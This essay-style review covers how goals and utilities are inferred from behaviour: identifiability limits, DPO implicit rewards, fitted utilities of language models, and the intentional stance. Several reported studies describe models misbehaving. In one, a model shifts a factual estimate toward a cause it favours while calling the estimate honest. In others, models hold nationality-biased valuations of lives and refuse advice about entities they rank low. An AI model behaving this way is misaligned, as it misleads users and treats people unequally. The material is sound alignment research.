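Armstrong and Mindermann say that this part of the argument is only a conjecture. If it is false, simplicity gives us no reason to prefer the absurd pairs, but no reason to prefer the sensible one either. They do prove that reversing the signs of both planner and reward hardly changes the length of the program. So even if the friends' account were the simplest of the others, an account in which Maya wants the exact opposite would be about as simple.

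The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character. Some people have proposed other measures, such as counting the program's running time or requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Counting running time doesn't change the result for the indifferent planner. Requiring equal complexity rules out the pairs above, but not mixtures that use an indifferent planner in some situations and a crude rational one in the rest.

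People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, and that machines will need such assumptions too. The theorem therefore shows that a machine can't learn what we want just by watching us, without prior assumptions. A few modest assumptions might be enough, so the theorem doesn't show that machines can't learn what we want at all.

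One could also look inside the agent to infer its reward function. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, so she will win unless he has four tens. She calls his bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confident play, that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but her behaviour is the same. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to know that a variable labelled "cards" represents the cards. Brains and neural networks don't come with such labels.

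### The cost of a wrong assumption

The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but not always. In the standard version, the natural log of the odds of choosing one option over another equals the difference in their values multiplied by a number called the precision. Suppose Ben wants to eat fewer doughnuts, but when he passes the bakery he buys a doughnut instead of an apple 80% of the time. With a precision of 1, the assumption implies that he values the doughnut ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, more than the apple. An assistant that relies on this estimate will order him doughnuts, and more data showing the same behaviour will only increase its confidence in the mistaken estimate.

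Noisy rationality allows for random mistakes, but Ben's weakness is systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier findings that systematic mistakes like this distort the inference, and that a wrong model of people's rewards can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

A smaller error can also mislead. Suppose Ben chooses carefully when he spends money, with a precision of 2, and carelessly when he picks a film, with a precision of 0.5. If he favours one option 80% of the time in both cases, the true difference in value is 0.69 for the purchase and 2.77 for the film. An observer who assumes a precision of 1 throughout will put both at 1.39. The observer correctly identifies which option Ben prefers in each case, but will undervalue films relative to money by a factor of four.

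Cao and colleagues point out that many methods tacitly assume that the agent cares only about immediate reward. Such a method would infer that someone who queues for an hour to buy bread enjoys queueing. A system may also cause the behaviour it interprets. If it shows someone manipulative advertisements and they buy the product, it may infer that they really like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that two explanations fit such a case equally well. The person may be rational and have a reward function that includes the product, or the advertisements may have overridden their planner without changing their reward function.

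### Direct preference optimisation

When engineers train language models on human preferences, they fix the planner by assumption. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, which is normally a copy of the language model from before this training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model.

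Write π(y|x) for the probability that the language model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability in the reference model. For each prompt, the older method tries to maximise the average, over the model's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where r is the reward and the positive number β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. To find the best policy, define

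π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. This policy starts from the reference model and makes each answer more likely the higher its reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r turns the quantity to be maximised into β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log(π/π\*). That average is the KL divergence, a measure of how much π differs from π\*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*, so the last equation gives the reward in terms of the best policy.

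The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards, so this term cancels. Engineers can then adjust the language model until its probabilities match people's judgements, without calculating Z or training a reward model.

The phrase "secretly a reward model" in the paper's subtitle refers to the fact that the equation also works backwards. For any language model, reference model and value of β, we can define the reward of each answer as β log(π/π_ref). The model is then exactly optimal for that reward, even if nobody trained it on preferences. Like Shah's function, this implicit reward comes from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Rafailov and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild assumptions every reward function can be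 written in this form, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The converse is the useful part for engineers, because it means the method doesn't restrict which preferences a model can learn.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the planner here is the rule that turns r into π\*. Once the planner is fixed, the policy determines the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. But the reference model is part of the planner, so changing the reference model changes the inferred reward. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a prompt and chooses A 80% of the time, with β = 0.1.

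| Reference model's probability of A | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B | A's reward minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.047 | 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.092 | +0.139 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.012 | 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.069 | −0.081 |

The trained model answers A 80% of the time in every row, but the sign of its implicit reward depends on the reference model. The trained model seems to favour A if the reference model chose A half the time, but B if the reference model chose A 90% of the time. This is because the implicit reward measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is useful for finding out what training encouraged, but the 80% is a better guide to which answer the model will give.

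### How well implicit rewards generalise

From the start, the method worked well for training models. In one experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. GPT-4 judged the summaries from the model trained with the new method better about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with standard reinforcement learning. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. Hu, Kong and colleagues later proved in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) that rewriting the reward in terms of the policy causes flaws in methods of this type. For instance, these methods do not always keep a model close to its reference model in the best way.

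The implicit reward can be less accurate than a separately trained, explicit reward model at picking the answer that people preferred. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. On data like the training data, the two did about equally well, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90%. Across five kinds of change in the data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

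Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language model, on the same data and with the same loss. The models differed only in how they scored an answer. The explicit model used a small output layer to turn the network's internal representation of the answer into a number, while the implicit model calculated its score from the probabilities of the answer's words.

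In the clearest experiment, the models learned to prefer answers that agree with a statement to answers that disagree with it. The training data contained four wordings of each kind of answer. The explicit model and the implicit reward both ranked these wordings perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have achieved 50%, so the implicit reward had not just failed to recognise the paraphrases but almost always ranked them in reverse.

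Their mathematical analysis suggests why. Training raises the probability of the exact words in the preferred answer, which can lower the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, even synonyms. In a simplified case with one-word answers and fixed internal representations, they prove that the implicit and explicit reward models both fit the training data perfectly after training, but the implicit model does no better than guessing on words it hasn't seen. The explicit model can still rank those words correctly if the representations capture their meaning.

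Others had suggested that implicit rewards do worse because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the model must find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The language model never produced a correct route, but on new networks its implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%.

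This result also shows that an implicit reward may have little to do with what a model does. If β = 0.1 and training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the route's implicit reward is 0.1 × ln(1000), or about 0.69. That is five times the largest gap in the table above, but the model will still practically never give that answer.

On ordinary data, the results are less one-sided. The researchers trained six language models with one to eight billion weights, on either general conversation or mathematics, and measured how often each kind of reward picked the better answer.

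| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Similar conversations | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Conversation | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Conversation | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar problems | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Conversation and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

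Implicit reward models did poorly when the wording changed, but after training on conversation they were clearly more accurate than explicit reward models on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The two kinds of model can fit the same comparisons and still give different results on new ones, and neither is always more reliable.

Engineers still use implicit rewards. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes methods that use them to score each step of an answer, even though the training data record only whether the whole answer was correct. As with shaping, there are many ways to divide the same total among the steps, so the total can be correct even if the scores for individual steps are wrong.

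### Fitting preferences and errors together

One can try to estimate the planner and the reward together instead of assuming a fixed planner. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this for three language models with about 30 billion weights each. The models played three games with a scripted partner, for up to five rounds. The utility function weighted the model's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the inequality between them and an effect on the environment. Five other parameters described the model's errors: how closely it followed the values of its options, how much it discounted the future, how often it looked only one step ahead, how much it tended to repeat its last action, and how often it chose at random.

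In one of the games, players decide how many of their ten tokens to contribute to a public good. Suppose each token returns 0.6 to the player who contributes it and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner always copies the model's last contribution. The model loses 0.4 on each token it contributes but gains 0.8 in the next round, when the partner copies it. A selfish model that plans ahead will therefore contribute, and so will a short-sighted model that cares equally about both players. If the model contributes nothing, it may be selfish and short-sighted. The final round has no later reward to plan for, so the selfish planner should stop contributing, while the model that cares about both players should continue. The researchers varied the number of rounds, the partner's rule and the payoffs across 500 scenarios per game, which let them distinguish many explanations that they could not have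 distinguished with a single game.

The researchers also had to make assumptions. Doubling all the weights and halving the precision leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so they required the sizes of the main weights to add up to 1. They didn't allow negative weights on earnings or the environment, or negative precision. These limits exclude an anti-rational player who tries to lose money and fails. Their statistical method also favoured explanations with few errors unless the data suggested otherwise. These choices are sensible, but they are assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann proved necessary, and the games can't confirm them.

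The best evidence for the fitted models is that they predict choices they were not fitted to. The researchers had instructed the language models to adopt various priorities, such as caring only about the environment. In scenarios held back from the fitting, fitted models that estimated both the language models' preferences and their errors predicted choices better than those that took the instructed priorities as given and estimated only the errors. They also did better than fitted models that estimated preferences but assumed the language models plan perfectly.

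A fit from one game usually predicted the model's choices in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the instructed priorities would have. It predicted the overall results of those choices, such as how much each player earned, less reliably. Preferences estimated from separate questionnaire-style choices carried over to the games less well. When the models had no instructed priorities, their questionnaire choices suggested that they valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own, but in the games they gave their partner's earnings almost no weight.

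Abels and colleagues say that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. When they told the models to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight averaged 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but only 0.42 in a game about managing a shared resource. The models may have given the environment less weight in that game, or they may have given it just as much weight but failed to identify which actions would protect it.

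## Utility functions fitted to the choices of language models

Abels and colleagues chose the four terms of their utility function in advance. Researchers can assume less by giving every outcome its own utility and fitting all the utilities to a language model's answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 500 outcomes and 23 models, and concluded that value systems have emerged in AI. Their evidence comes from real systems rather than axioms, but its importance depends on whether the fitted utilities predict anything besides more answers to the same kind of question.

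### A bell curve for every outcome

The outcomes were short sentences such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt described two of them, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Some models favour an option because of its position, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome. To avoid asking about all 124,750 pairs, they started with a random selection and then concentrated on pairs that seemed close in utility and whose outcomes had rarely come up.

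Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assumes that the language model chooses the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

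where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z.

Suppose an apartment has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a kayak has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 1.2 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model should choose the apartment with probability Φ(1.2), or about 88%. If a horse has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the model should choose it over the kayak 73% of the time. By the same calculation, it should choose the apartment over the horse 76% of the time, even if nobody has asked it to compare them.

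Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their answers contained fewer cycles like the pizza diner's. In the largest models, less than 1% of random triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Answering by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted answers that the researchers had left out of the fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

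These results bear on completeness and transitivity, two of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities behaved like expected utilities. If they did, a coin toss between the apartment and the kayak in the example above would have a utility of 0.9, and the model would choose it about as often as the horse. They measured the utilities of such lotteries separately and compared them with the averages of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. The discrepancy shrank as models became more capable, including when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, such as the probability of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election.

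Another test used open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network as it processes text. In larger models, a probe predicted an outcome's utility almost as well as the fit to the choices did.

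Some of the values were disturbing. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives, then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves gave the same utility. By this measure, the utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. When the same model is asked directly, its answer may be that it doesn't value one country's people above another's.

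### What a good fit shows

A Thurstonian fit is much more informative than Shah's U(h, a), because it can fail to match a model's answers. It has two numbers for each outcome, so 1,000 numbers must account for the answers to up to 124,750 questions. If a model always answered "A", it would choose every outcome half the time, and the fit would show only that the model had no preferences. If its answers often formed cycles, no assignment of means could reproduce them. The fit also predicts decisions outside the data used to construct it.

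The held-back questions, however, involve outcomes the researchers had already measured, in a format they had already used. Success on them shows that one ranking underlies a model's answers to that kind of question, but not that the ranking covers outcomes outside the list or affects what the model does when nobody asks for a preference.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do. Mazeika and colleagues mainly measured stated preferences, since a model that chose the kayak never received one. The open-ended questions come closer to ordinary use, but they are still questions about what the model would choose.

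### Writing for a preferred cause

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do better work when success would bring about an outcome they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models on each of four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and political policies. The 28 fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices correctly on average, and the least accurate predicted 88.9%.

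*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, reports that most of the rankings were sensible. The models preferred saving more lives to fewer, and elephants to cockroaches. But they also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims much more highly than Christians.

The researchers then asked the models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each prompt presented the task as a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's text won. In each of 8,400 comparisons, the same model wrote two texts from prompts that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the texts without seeing the outcomes, and the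 majority decided which one won.

The researchers also changed the prompts in other ways, to check that the writing could improve and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the text from the first prompt in each row won, excluding ties.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First text won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
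| Request for effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A highly ranked outcome made no reliable difference for any of the seven models on any of the four tasks. A request for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 model-task combinations. It also changed countable features of the texts. For example, it made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, whereas a highly ranked outcome added fewer than two.

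Zhou and Ackerman found that the models did not write better when the two outcomes were further apart in utility, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not lead to better texts than a competition with no prize. This counts against the explanation that the preferred outcomes simply weren't attractive enough. The models weren't already doing their best either, since adding a request for effort to a prompt offering to fund a children's hospital improved the writing substantially. Without that request, the prompt did as well as a highly ranked outcome. A preferred outcome still had no effect when the models could reason before writing their essays.

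The result for harmful causes makes the experiment harder to interpret. It shows that a model's writing can depend on what success would bring about, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. But they chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, not because of the models' own rankings. Training against helping with harm may therefore affect writing quality in a way that an ordinary preference doesn't.

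Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. Their results support this for the effort models put into writing, although the interval does not rule out a small effect. They did not test the most advanced models of the time, and a model might act on its preferences in other settings.

### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

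If a model values something, the value should also apply to outcomes that weren't on the original list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They had an AI model write three less desirable and three more desirable versions of each statement, changing a single property in steps. For the discovery of a new species, the steps might range from a minor variety of beetle to an unknown branch of life. They kept 100 of these seven-step "ladders" after people and another AI model had checked them.

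They compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times. This gave 3,000 curves for each model. Each curve shows how often the model chose each of the seven versions over one fixed statement. A curve passes the test if it never falls from one step to the next. If a model chooses the fourth version 10 times out of 20 and the fifth only 9 times, the curve fails, even if it rises at every other step.

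The table gives the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The last two columns show how often each model chose the better version when comparing two steps of the same ladder.

| Model | Curves that never fall: no reasoning | With reasoning | Better version chosen: no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
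| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

The models almost always recognised the better version when they compared two versions directly, so they had not simply misunderstood the ladders. But they could choose A over B, choose an improved A over A, and then choose B over the improved A. Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. Reasoning did not help every family of models. It lowered the share of passing curves for GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

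Across 16 versions of the models tested, 59.5% of curves passed on average. This figure understates how regular the curves are, because a curve passes only if all six of its steps are right. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 92% of the time would pass on only about 61% of its curves. Seven different values in random order would pass once in 5,040 times. The researchers' less strict measures also show a strong pattern. The closest curve that never changes direction accounted for 93% of the variation on average, and position on the ladder helped to predict choices held back from the fitting.

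The test is also lenient in that a completely flat curve passes. A model that always prefers the fixed statement gets a perfect score, and so does one that always answers "A", since it chooses every version half the time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its average curves were notably flat, and only 58% of them had a statistically reliable trend. Flatness may be reasonable when every version of a statement is better than the alternative, but a flat curve provides little information about the model's values.

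Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores for statements about religion and personal freedom, and the highest for those about life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, one utility function may describe a model well on uncontroversial subjects but poorly on controversial ones.

### Tasks that models have to carry out

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) measured revealed preferences by requiring 20 models from ten developers to begin the task they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between two questions and then answered the one they picked. In another, they chose between professional tasks, such as ones in real estate or engineering. The researchers stopped work on these tasks after 300 tokens (short pieces of text) to save money, but the models did not know they would be stopped.

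More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. Some of this correlation came from weaker models that favoured options in one position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for the professional tasks, where it could easily have arisen by chance. Wang and colleagues think the full results are more representative, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is a reasonable judgement about coherence, but a model can learn to ignore the order of two options without acquiring values.

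The models also avoided tedious work. Given a choice between a short version of a task and one twice as long, they chose the short version more often for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically than for creative tasks such as inventing metaphors. The comparison controlled for answer length, so a general preference for short answers doesn't explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models.

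Preferences carried over between settings too. The researchers let the models write about whatever they liked, and 84% of the essays were contemplative. They then created questions meant to elicit similar writing, and nearly every model preferred these to ordinary questions from Quora. But the new questions were also the only ones in that comparison written by AI, and the models generally preferred well-written questions, so style may account for part of the result.

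Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that the aims of training don't explain them. For example, developers have little reason to want an assistant that avoids tedious work. But the researchers could not compare the models with versions trained only to predict text, so they can't tell which stage of training produced the preferences.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its probabilities and a decision, then look for the weights on different mistakes that would best explain the decision. According to Wang and colleagues, the study found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences.

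### Advice, refusals and persistence

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured how five models ranked 72 entities that might receive a donation, then tested the models in separate conversations where users asked which of two entities to donate to. The models' advice closely followed their own preferences, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

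The effects on other work were small and inconsistent. The researchers gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no reliable pattern. On harder tasks that required tools, such as finding security flaws, no model showed a significant effect, but the experiment was too small to detect a small effect.

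Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training for helpfulness may make models try equally hard whoever benefits. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text, strong enough to produce consistent rankings but too shallow to affect how well a model reads. The second explanation also fits the models' advice, because asking which charity a user should support is very similar to asking which charity the model prefers.

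Preferences can nevertheless affect answers that should not depend on them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all the giraffes in the world. The user added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most of the models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an estimate of at most 40 million for the good cause to receive the donation. In the summary of its reasoning, the model starts at 54 million, passes through 52.6, 48 and 41 million, and stops at 36 million, repeatedly calling its estimates honest.

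In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues asked three models to send money using a tool that always returned an error. Unlike in the writing experiment, the models tried harder when they liked the recipient more. The correlation between stated liking and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A direction inside the network

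A probe can predict a utility that the network doesn't use. A network has to represent whether a task is about mathematics or violence, and a probe could predict preferences from the topic alone. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out for two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

The researchers fitted utilities to the models' choices between tasks and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from the network's internal activity. The probe's weights define a direction in that activity, which they call a preference vector. On new tasks, the predicted and fitted utilities had a correlation of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlation stayed above 0.8 on topics they had left out of the probe's training. A probe that used only a separate network's representation of the text was less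 accurate.

Better evidence comes from changing the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When Gemma acted as its usual assistant, harmless tasks scored 4.52 higher on the probe than harmful ones. When Gemma was prompted to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. Harmless tasks still scored higher on the probe based on the text alone, so the wording of the prompt doesn't easily explain the reversal.

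The researchers also added the preference vector to Gemma's activity at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. Varying the strength and sign of this change moved the probability that Gemma chose a given task from about 1% to 99%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that something along the preference vector influences Gemma's choices. But in Qwen, the same kind of intervention had no comparable effect, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences more accurately than Gemma's.

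A vector found in the usual assistant also helped predict utilities and affected choices when Gemma played other characters. The evil character's utilities had a slight negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15), but the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. That prediction is weak, but a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences would have had a negative correlation. Intervening along the vector strongly affected the choices of all six characters tested. Strengthening it during open-ended conversation made the evil character more evil.

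In Qwen, a probe trained on the usual assistant did not predict the preferences of a version that the researchers had trained to be sadistic, nor did a probe trained on the sadistic version predict the assistant's. Even for Gemma, Gilg and colleagues make "an existence claim, not a uniqueness one". They found several probes at right angles to one another that all tracked preferences on the kind of tasks used in training, so an engineer who edited one direction could not assume that it contained everything the model valued.

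### When a preference affects behaviour

These findings conflict only if a preference that decides a choice must also affect everything else a model does. A translator may strongly prefer one client's cause to another's and still translate equally well for both. The writing experiment therefore shows only that these preferences didn't affect the quality of the models' writing, not that the models lack preferences.

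Preferences had their clearest effects where the model had to decide between options, such as two tasks, two charities, or answering and refusing. Gilg and colleagues' intervention also acted on a choice of this kind. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, the model had to decide after each failed payment whether to try again. The giraffe estimate directly determined which cause received the money. But a model writing an essay never has to compare the outcome on offer with another, and few of its word choices obviously affect who gets funded. This explanation fits the results, but none of the experiments tested it directly.

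The studies also measure different things. A high correlation shows that two rankings agree, but the effect can still be tiny. In one model that Slama and colleagues tested, preference and reading accuracy correlated at 0.64, yet accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, or roughly 60 more correct answers out of 9,427. Zhou and Ackerman's judges could have missed a similarly small improvement in writing.

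The claims about coherence differ for a similar reason. Two random outcomes from a list of 500 are often far apart in utility, so small inconsistencies rarely produce a cycle. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together, so the same inconsistencies show up more often. A model that always answers "A" passes Ajayi and colleagues' test but produces many cycles in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the order of the options is random. This could make weak models look better in one study and worse in the other. It can't fully explain the difference, because the small model Llama-3.1-8B passed on 60.0% of its ladder curves, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning, and most of its curves showed a reliable trend. So whether coherence rises with capability depends on how one measures it.

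A fitted utility function also describes a particular model in a particular role and setting. Changing the character that Gemma plays changes the function. The mismatch that Abels and colleagues found between questionnaire answers and choices in games persisted in the final round, most consistently for the models' own earnings. Poor planning cannot explain this, because the models had nothing left to plan for in that round.

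GPT-4o's apparent willingness to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life is therefore weak evidence that it would scheme to bring about such a trade. Zhou and Ackerman argue that such seemingly misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern, and they may be right when it comes to the quality of a translation. But Slama and colleagues' results suggest that a model with these preferences would probably follow its ranking of countries if someone asked it which of two countries' hospitals to fund.

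## Measuring whether a goal explains what a system does

Fitted utilities predict what a language model will choose when asked, but the claim that a system has a goal covers much more of its behaviour. Shah's U(h, a) fits any behaviour, so to check this claim, researchers have designed tests that a system can fail. Many of these tests are based on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### The intentional stance

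Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, a fact inside the person that an observer can guess at. On the other, it is like having style or talent, which depends partly on the judge's interests. Dennett's own view takes something from each. Adopting the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether its predictions come true isn't up to them. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that the patterns we describe with beliefs and desires "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor".

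The main alternative is the physical stance, which predicts a system's behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's construction. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances using Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". A game-playing computer is at the other extreme, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description. For example, one network in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of weights.

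Without a comparison of this kind, the intentional stance rules nothing out. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that for every deterministic system there is some combination of goal and beliefs that makes its behaviour uniquely optimal. For instance, we can always suppose the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of achieving its goal. They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", since it challenges any attempt to recognise agents by their behaviour. They also admit that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, a way to pick out the useful attributions.

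### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues make the comparison with Bayes' rule. An observer has a record of a system's inputs and outputs and considers two hypotheses, which start out equally likely. A device follows a rule that turns its inputs and past outputs directly into its next output. An agent has a utility function and takes the best action for it, apart from occasional random mistakes. Each hypothesis covers many possible rules or utility functions, so the observer averages over them:

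P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_device is the same average over devices. In the general version of the test, these averages give less weight to complicated descriptions. A description that takes L bits gets a weight of 2^−L, so each additional bit halves the weight.

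In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on what is in front of the triangle (six possibilities) and the triangle's last move (four possibilities). The device is therefore a table with 24 entries, each one of four moves. There are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such tables, but only four goals, one for each balloon.

The penalty counts against a utility function that merely lists the policy. Each entry in a table takes two bits, so a table takes 48 bits and has a weight of 2^−48. Suppose a triangle follows the walls, and someone describes it as an agent that earns a point whenever it makes the move in its table. This utility function has to contain the whole table, plus perhaps 10 bits of instructions for turning the table into points, so its weight is 2^−58. The device and agent descriptions both predict every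 move perfectly, so the odds are 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of a device.

A real goal does much better, because naming one balloon out of four takes only two bits. If a triangle's moves tested all 24 entries, and both a goal and a single table predicted them perfectly, the odds would be 2^46 to 1, or about 70 trillion to 1, in favour of the triangle being an agent.

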